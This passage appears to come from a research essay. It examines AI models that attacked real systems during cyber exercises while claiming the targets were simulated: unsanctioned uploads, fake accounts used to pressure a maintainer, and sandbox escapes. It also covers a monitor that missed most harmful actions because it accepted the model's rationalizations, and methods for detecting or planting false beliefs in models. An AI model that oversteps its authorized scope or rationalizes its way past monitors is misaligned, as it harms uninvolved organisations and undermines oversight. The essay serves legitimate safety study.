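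Mythos 5 behaved differently when the correction was plainer. The researchers added one line to a result, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a copy built for the exercise. In these replays, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

In another test, the researchers added a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The message's effect depended on how recently it had appeared in the model's context.

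| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. Information about scope can evidently stop the model, but a few turns of the model's own activity can outweigh that information. The decline was slowing by the third turn, so the results don't show how much a rule stated at the beginning would still influence the model hours later.

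### The model that stopped by itself

After the research model lost its target, it used about 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) trying to work out whether the internet it could reach was real. The evidence was more mixed than for Mythos 5. The certificates were genuine, but some replies arrived implausibly fast and a well-known public store of files was missing. The model decided it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet.

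Anthropic again showed the observations one at a time to a separate copy of the model, which judged 66% of them to be evidence of a real system. In its original reasoning, the model had counted only 31% as evidence of a real system, 38% as evidence of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and had given no verdict on the other 7%. When the researchers replayed this stage, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation, so the original mistake was not a fluke.

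The model's eventual decision to stop may have been. In July, it was Anthropic's best reason for optimism. But when the researchers replayed the transcript from the moment it recognised a real company, allowing up to 10 actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If each further 10 actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would be

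$$1-0.945^{10}\approx 43\%$$

If the decisions aren't independent, it could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

This model's beliefs clearly affected its actions. It stopped in every replay when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and in 14% of replays when they used a neutral opening. It never stopped when they began with a statement that the internet was simulated, or when they replaced the company's name with an invented one. But when they replayed the earlier deliberation with only unambiguous evidence of reality, the model left the real targets alone and always began looking for simulated ones. Anthropic thinks this search could have led it to mistake another real system for a simulated one.

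It worked better to tell the model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. The model took this exit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In replays from the later point when it was debating whether the internet was real, it took the exit within 10 turns 40% of the time. The exit was therefore most effective before the model had put effort into an alternative. To use it, the model also didn't need to know what was real, only that it couldn't finish the task.

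When the researchers asked the research model a leading question about whether it had treated evidence for a simulation as decisive and explained away the rest, it admitted at least some bias in every answer and fully conceded the point in 60% of them. This is weak evidence about its original reasoning, because language models tend to agree with their users. The model's behavior after a different question is more revealing. When the researchers asked whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it then carried on with the task, usually after either arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing its plans.

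### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 did not think its target was simulated. When Anthropic asked at various points whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system, which it assumed because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the name matched. When asked more openly what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated real company.

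A one-in-four chance of attacking an uninvolved company is a strong reason to stop and check, but only 1.5% of replays contained any reasoning about who owned the system or had authorised the attack. When the researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not, so it could evidently work out the answer when prompted.

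The researchers then added different kinds of information to the transcript and measured how often the model acted against the company.

| Information added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
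| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made no real difference, as expected, because Opus 4.7 already thought the company was real. Information about permission did make a difference, so the model's factual error was about what the exercise allowed. The operator's note is harder to interpret than the banner because it is also an order, which a model might obey without changing its beliefs.

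The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption. It never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, but in 87% of that reasoning it described the attacks as aimed at parts of the exercise. In about 1%, it raised the possibility that the machines belonged to someone unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely and did not replay it.

### What the models' internal activity adds

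Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had but did not write down. One tool measures how closely the model's activity resembles its usual activity before a particular word. In sentences describing the environment as simulated, activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. A second tool uses a language model to describe the activity in prose. These descriptions included some indication that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation.

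These results are consistent with the change in answers to private questions, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive. The second tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and without a rate for comparable passages it is hard to know how many of the 44 cases are errors. The tool also described 103 of 2,430 answers about harm as attempts to justify continuing. Anthropic notes that those answers did argue that the situation was simulated, so the tool may have been describing the text rather than a hidden motive. The research model allowed a better comparison. The tool found a stable sign of rationalization in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model said it would stop and then continued, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

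### A monitor that believed the reasoning

The false account of the situation also weakened a safeguard. Anthropic used a monitor based on Opus 4.8 to review transcripts of the incidents after the fact for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

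Hiding the reasoning from the monitor isn't a general solution. When the monitor saw only the research model's actions and results, it flagged nothing. It caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. A different classifier, which blocks dangerous actions before they happen, would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier's instructions allow.

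### A second attack, with internet access allowed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently examined Mythos 5 after a separate incident in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed. AISI had reported earlier that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also exceeded the test's limits in one of its 35 runs.

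Nobody had told Mythos 5 that it was offline, so the operator's false statement can't explain this attack. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model correctly decided that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real". But it appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the test.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. The problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

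AISI's researchers started each replay from a summary of the model's actions so far, and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not reduce the rate of attacks. That seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain sentence stopped the PyPI upload. Placement may partly explain the difference, since Anthropic put its sentence in the most recent result, where the scope reminder had also worked best. The AISI replays were also simulations, so the model was right that no real person was there, though its reasons were bad.

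### Do newer models behave better, or notice the test?

Anthropic built simulated tests based on the incidents. In one, the only way to find the flag was outside the permitted scope. In another, models could finish ordinary programming tasks only by probing or breaking out of a restricted environment. Anthropic also scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 was the best score.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the capture-the-flag test | Attempted escape in the programming test | Average biased-reasoning score |
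|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | Above 4.5 |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | About 4 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | About 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | About 1.6 |

The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5. Opus 4.6, an older model, reasoned at least as badly as Mythos 5 but did serious harm far less often, so the biased reasoning that Anthropic emphasizes may not fully explain the harm. Another older model, Sonnet 4.6, tried to escape in 70% of runs. That was more often than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had described as the worst model on every test.

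A third test imitated the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. None of Anthropic's released models reproduced the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flawed tasks did in 38% of runs.

In every capture-the-flag run where a model did serious harm, it had said that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the entire environment as simulated in 76% of such runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people as bots or actors. These statements were true, so the results are hard to apply to real systems. A test of whether a model wrongly dismisses reality has to be realistic enough that dismissing it would be unreasonable.

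Transcripts of the real attacks avoid this difficulty. At a point just before a decisive step in each transcript, Anthropic asked nine models whether the systems involved were real. For the Opus 4.7 transcript, nearly all said yes almost every time. For the other two, Mythos 5.1 did best, saying yes about 65% and 79% of the time, while Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 ranged from 0% to 22%. Models can therefore differ greatly in how well they tell real use from a test, but how much they differ depends on the case. However, the models were judging another model's transcript rather than their own work.

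More recent models rarely break out of restricted environments in testing. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). In Anthropic's later Siren test, Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series in at most 1.6% (Exame, *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras*, 2026).

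It isn't clear how much of this improvement would carry over to real use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' conduct.

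A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse or better. Mythos 5 treated the thought that nothing was real as permission to attack, whereas another model might behave well because it thinks someone is grading it. Researchers therefore need to know what each model does when it thinks it is in a test, as well as how often it mentions tests.

### The search for a cause in training

Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, and it suspects that this may bias the models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. It searched Mythos 5's training for episodes in which the model excused a reckless, dishonest or destructive act by saying that its surroundings were simulated, and found this in about 0.025% of episodes. Most came from a group of tasks that required operating a website or application, some of which had a flaw that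 made the intended solution unavailable. In one of these tasks, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, without clear permission, on the grounds that it was in a test environment anyway.

Mythos 5 did this less often as its training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded the excuse consistently. Late in training, the rate was higher for Opus 5 (0.21% in the affected kinds of task) than for Mythos 5 (0.14%), although Opus 5 behaved better in the later tests.

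Practice environments may still be harmful. The search counted only episodes in which a model both behaved badly and used the excuse. A model could also learn to expect simulations from the far more numerous episodes in which it behaved well and really was in one. A search for misconduct would not find this problem, which is the same kind of distorted base rate as in the earlier example of a customer's phone number.

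Anthropic has better evidence about what reduces biased reasoning. It developed some deliberately impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting that they were impossible and stopping. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without because employees found it much more usable and the tasks seemed to make the model lazy. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a half-trained version with an average biased-reasoning score of about 5.2 and continued its training with a wider range of such tasks. Its score fell to about 2.8. The released model, which had started from the same half-trained version, scored 4.1.

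### False belief, rationalization or indifference

The July diagnosis fits the research model best, because changing what that model believed determined whether it attacked. Having a task to finish biased its false belief, since it judged the same evidence differently without one. Opus 4.7's important false belief was about permission, and it could have corrected that belief by asking itself a simple question.

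Mythos 5 is the hardest case to explain. Complete indifference to whether its targets were real would not explain why one plain sentence ended the original upload. An honest false belief would not explain why the model became more confident as evidence against that belief grew, or why it withdrew its doubts when someone pointed out what they implied. Rationalization explains this behavior better, but it doesn't require the model to have known the truth and hidden it. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. A habit of producing reasons to continue, reinforced by rereading those reasons, could have led to the same behavior.

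The choice between belief and indifference is also partly a matter of degree. Suppose an agent gains $G$ from completing an attack in a simulation and causes a loss of $L$ if its target is real. If it puts the chance of a real target at 10% and continues, then it acts as if

$$0.9\,G>0.1\,L,\quad\text{or}\quad L<9G$$

Mythos 5 sometimes acknowledged a 10% chance that it was on the real internet. At that probability, continuing would make sense only if harm to an uninvolved company mattered less than nine times as much as finding a flag in an exercise. But the model may have acted on a different estimate from the one it stated. If that estimate was much lower, it could have cared much more about the harm and still continued.

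However this is resolved, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

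## How could a distorted world model be detected?

Anthropic's models had already attacked real systems when the company investigated what they had believed. It would be better to find a false belief before a system acts on it. The simplest way to do this is to compare the system's predictions with what happens, which requires no access to its internal workings.

### Checking predictions against the world

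Suppose a person looks into the maintenance room 60 times, at random hours of the day and night. At the true occupancy rate of 5%, the chance of finding someone there at least once is

$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 95\%$$

If the machine's estimate of 0.1% were right, the chance would be only about 6%. Thirty daytime checks would work just as well, because the daytime rate is 9.9%, but 60 checks at night would not reveal the error, because the machine's estimate is accurate at night. The person only has to look, so these checks can expose the error before anyone gets hurt.

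Confirming a low estimate takes far more checks than refuting it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the person would need about 3,000 checks without finding anyone. About 300 such checks would be enough to show that the machine is right to start work, since that depends only on whether the rate is below the threshold of just under 1%.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, and infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is generous, since a car that fails exactly that often has a 37% chance of passing the test. Reaching 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per million miles would take three million miles without an intervention. They add that the result holds only while conditions stay the same, and that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars after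 getting used to them.

A calibration test groups many forecasts by stated probability and checks whether, for example, events forecast at 5% happen 5% of the time. With balanced logs, the earlier machine that could represent only a single rate for all hours would pass, because it would forecast 5% before every visit and be right on average. Yet its forecast would be too high every night and too low every day. To see this, the tester would have to group the visits by hour, which requires already suspecting that the hour matters.

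Averages can also hide errors in the few forecasts that affect decisions, because planners tend to select the plans that their models overrate. A more relevant test measures how many of the plans that succeed in the model's predictions also succeed in reality. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models that predict in text, calls this the consistency ratio. It reports that the ratio stays high in structured environments but drops in open-ended ones unless developers anchor the predictions. However, the test requires someone to carry out the plans, which is unacceptable if one of them might delete a real database. The ratio also does not count good plans that the model wrongly predicts will fail.

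Developers can look for distribution shift without knowing any outcomes. A common method is to train a classifier to tell inputs from training apart from inputs from actual use. If it does better than chance, the two sets differ. With equal numbers of each, a classifier given the hour of the maintenance machine's visits would be right 75% of the time, because every daytime visit must come from actual use. This test can show that conditions have changed, but not that the change has made a belief false. A classifier could do equally well if someone had repainted the door. The test would also miss the change to daytime visits if the records left out the hour and the room looked the same day and night.

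Some planners use disagreement between models as a measure of uncertainty, and it can also serve as a test for distortion. The test works best when the models' data come from different sources. A second model trained on the badge reader's daytime records would immediately contradict the night-log model, although the disagreement alone wouldn't show which was wrong.

All these tests rely on the tested cases resembling the ones the system will face. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this makes it hard to rule out the possibility that a system recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

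### Testing whether correct answers rest on a coherent model

A system can also give correct answers without having an accurate picture of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are so rarely full.

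Two positions are different if some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so Vafa and colleagues test more than the next move. Their compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same position. When two histories lead to different positions, their distinction test checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

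The researchers applied these tests to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The networks learned from turn-by-turn directions between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections, based on taxi records. The researchers also introduced detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect.

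| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score (share of separating continuations recognised) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 1% chance of a detour at each step | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
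| Valid routes with a 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time, so that test alone would not have revealed its distorted model of the city. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the maps that the networks' directions implied, and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct directions, at the same rate as the networks' own errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the distortions.

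A model with a poor score can still make good decisions. The network trained on random routes failed the compression test half the time, but it handled almost every detour until detours became very frequent. GPT-4, a now outdated language model, solved all of the paper's seating puzzles for three people, although its compression score was only 0.21.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how a trained network generalises by giving it many small new tasks whose right answers depend only on the true state of the system, such as the positions, masses and speeds of planets. A network that relies on this state should extend what it learns in the same way to any two cases with the same state, and usually in different ways to cases with different states.

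They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. ($R^2$ measures how much of the variation a prediction captures, and 1 is perfect.) They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. A program that searches for formulas found a different law behind the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three left out distance altogether. A comparison model that received the true state yielded the correct law every time.

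In experiments with the board game Othello, researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, and it often produced a wrong board that had exactly the right set of legal moves. A network that learns to predict the next move seems to keep the distinctions it needs for that prediction and lose others. Similarly, a model could fail to distinguish a room containing a motionless person from an empty one if its training rarely rewarded it for telling them apart.

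The orbit result may not apply to transformers in general. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to a design choice. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins and had to learn which bins were close together, which it did poorly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks exact coordinates and added noise during training. Networks given the last 100 positions then represented the dimensions of each orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, in keeping with Kepler's description of orbits. Networks given only the last two positions represented Newton's forces instead, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999.

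The ellipse-fitting networks also predicted better over long periods. A test only for Newton's law would show that they lack it, but could fail to detect that they have a coherent model of another kind. Liu and colleagues speculate that such a model would fail in situations unlike its training data, where a force law would still hold. They used simpler orbits and looked inside the networks instead of testing how they generalised, so their reply isn't a direct refutation.

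Actively searching for failures can find errors that ordinary tests miss. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on records of chess games. They played each one against an opponent that always moved legally but chose the moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. On ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Against the opponent, every network made illegal moves. One of the most robust networks made them in about 39% of games, and in 86% when the games began with 60 random moves.

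These methods require a tester who already knows the truth, such as the map of Manhattan or the rules of chess, but nobody has a complete list of the signs that distinguish a real computer network from an exercise. A coherent model can also be false. The maintenance machine's model of the building would pass any test of coherence because the night logs it is based on contain no contradictions.

### Reading beliefs from a network's internals

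A truth probe tries to find out what a model represents as true without relying on what it writes. Researchers give the model statements that they know to be true or false and record its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce. If $h$ is the list of activations at the end of a statement, a typical probe calculates

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

and the researchers adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. They then apply the probe to statements it hasn't seen. An even simpler version sets $w$ to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. According to *What happens when you train models on false facts*, this version generalised at least as well in earlier experiments. Pushing a model's activations along the probe's direction also changed which statements the model judged to be true,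 which is good evidence that the model used the information.

That isn't always so. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to read the positions of the pieces from their chess networks, then tried to cause illegal moves by choosing positions that the probe would misread. The attack was weak, but when it succeeded against the networks with the most training data, at least four in five of the illegal moves were also illegal on the board the probe read. The networks contained a fairly accurate board, but it had little influence on their moves. However, the probes read only the last layer, and a network might use its representation of the board in an earlier one. The paper also cites researchers who argue that, in networks trained on Othello, the board a probe reads does affect the moves.

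It is harder to find out what a system knows when people don't know it themselves. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still shows it. The system may have worked this out to predict what the camera will show, but people see only the picture. They want to train a reporter, an extra component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's internal state.

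Training the reporter on cases that people have labelled, the obvious method, can't ensure that it translates what the system knows. A reporter that instead predicts what a person looking at the camera would believe would do equally well on those cases, because the two give the same answer whenever people are right. They differ only when people are fooled, which is when the reporter is needed.

Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. Suppose people mislabel 1% of the training cases because the picture misled them. The answers of the reporter that translates the system's knowledge then differ from the labels in those cases, while the answers of the one that predicts human beliefs match every label, so training favours the wrong reporter. Christiano, Cotra and Xu proposed a series of training methods to avoid this and described a way each could fail.

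Truth probes have the same weakness, because researchers can fit them only to statements whose truth people think they know. Even a simple probe could detect what people would say about a statement rather than whether it is true, because a language model learns from human writing and may already represent what people would say. Researchers can partly check for this by testing the probe on common misconceptions, where experts have settled the answer but most people get it wrong, but they have no such test for questions that nobody has settled.

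Even a perfect reporter would reveal only what the system represents. For the maintenance machine, it would output a 0.1% chance of finding someone in the room, and a person would still have to check that figure against how often the room is actually occupied.

### Planting a false belief to test the detectors

Researchers can't easily tell how well a belief detector works on ordinary models, because they don't know for certain what those models believe. One solution is to give a model a known false belief and see whether the detector finds it. In 2025, Rowan Wang and colleagues described a way to do this called synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes many realistic news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false claim for granted, and the researchers train the target model on them. The method resembles data poisoning, but the testers know which false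 claim they planted.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how deeply models hold such beliefs. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to the idea that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried stating each claim in a prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions, and editing the model's weights directly.

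They checked whether the model used the claim in related work, whether it defended the claim when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements.

| Test | Claim stated in a prompt | Claim trained in with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Related tasks and estimates | Model usually used the claim | Model usually used the claim |
| Instructions to doubt it, or a debate with another model | Model often gave it up | Model usually kept it |
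| Ordinary truth probe | Usually read the claim as true | Usually read the claim as true |

The most absurd claims were harder to plant in a model, and editing the weights directly mostly failed. In one practical task, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven. Models consistently acted on planted beliefs in tasks like this, although the training documents looked nothing like the tasks. The beliefs also hardly weakened when Slocum and colleagues made another model think for up to 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions.

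Training on documents can also change a model's behaviour when the documents contain no examples of the new behaviour. In the preliminary work *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flawed tasks but didn't demonstrate it. The model then exploited such tasks more or less often, depending on the documents.

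Slocum and colleagues also built a stricter detector. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and included 20 unaltered topics. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe recognised most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. These were the most plausible claims, and a dangerous false belief may well be plausible too. For example, a model could plausibly mistake a real computer network for part of an exercise, because realistic networks often are.

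The probe's successes may also overstate how well it would find a false belief that a model picked up from ordinary text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations, and that simple tools can use this bias to identify the subject. A detector could therefore pick up traces of the training instead of the falsehood. Slocum and colleagues included the true planted claims to guard against this, but their probe still responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, possibly because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

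Training a model to hold a false belief can also change its other beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a model with 3 billion parameters changed its beliefs on subjects that should have been unaffected. A model with 8 billion parameters kept those beliefs more stable, but didn't always extend the planted claim to closely related ones. A test that compares a model before and after the training could therefore detect changes across its beliefs without identifying the false one that was planted.

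The results also raise doubts about whether a model has one definite belief to detect. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have collections of belief-like tendencies rather than clear-cut beliefs, and that finding good ways to measure these tendencies is the main problem in this research. For safety, the tendencies that matter are the ones that operate when the model acts, because a model that can spot the false law in a text might still use it to calculate a spacecraft's path.

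### Telling a false belief from a false report

Suppose two machines both report that the maintenance room is empty when someone is inside. The first machine's world model represents the room as empty, while the second machine gives a false report even though its world model includes the person. Looking through the door would show that both reports are false, which is enough to stop the work, but it wouldn't show which machine has the distorted world model.

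Tests of coherence might help if the second machine used what it actually believed in tasks where it had no reason to hide it. For example, it might turn up the heating in a room that it says is empty. But using a claim in related tasks may not be good evidence of belief. In the experiments with planted claims, models that had only read a claim in a prompt used it in such tasks about as readily as models that had learned it in training, although many of the prompted models gave it up when challenged.

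Challenging the models did separate these two groups, but it measures how firmly a model sticks to a claim, not whether it believes the claim. An honest system should give up a weakly held belief when given a good argument, while a system with a reason to mislead could keep defending a claim it doesn't believe through any number of debates. Some cases also fall between the two groups. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training that makes a model more likely to accept whatever claims its prompt contains. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from an ordinary prompt, but they gave way under repeated argument more easily than beliefs instilled by training on documents.

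Changing the circumstances of the report, as Anthropic did with its private notes, gives better evidence. If a system's answer depends on who will read it, the difference can't come from what it believes about the room. Anthropic's comparison of evidence judged in and out of context can show that the task affected the judgement, but not whether it changed the model's belief or only its report. Both methods fail if the system gives the same false answer in all circumstances.

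Of the methods described here, only probes are meant to measure a belief directly, and they haven't yet been shown to distinguish a belief from a report. The ordinary probe classified most false claims as true even in models that had only read the claims in a prompt and later dropped them. Such a probe could mistake an instruction to act as if the room were empty for a belief that it is empty. The stricter probe distinguished most planted falsehoods from true statements, but Slocum and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the models disbelieved the falsehoods, because the training itself might have caused the difference that the probe detected.
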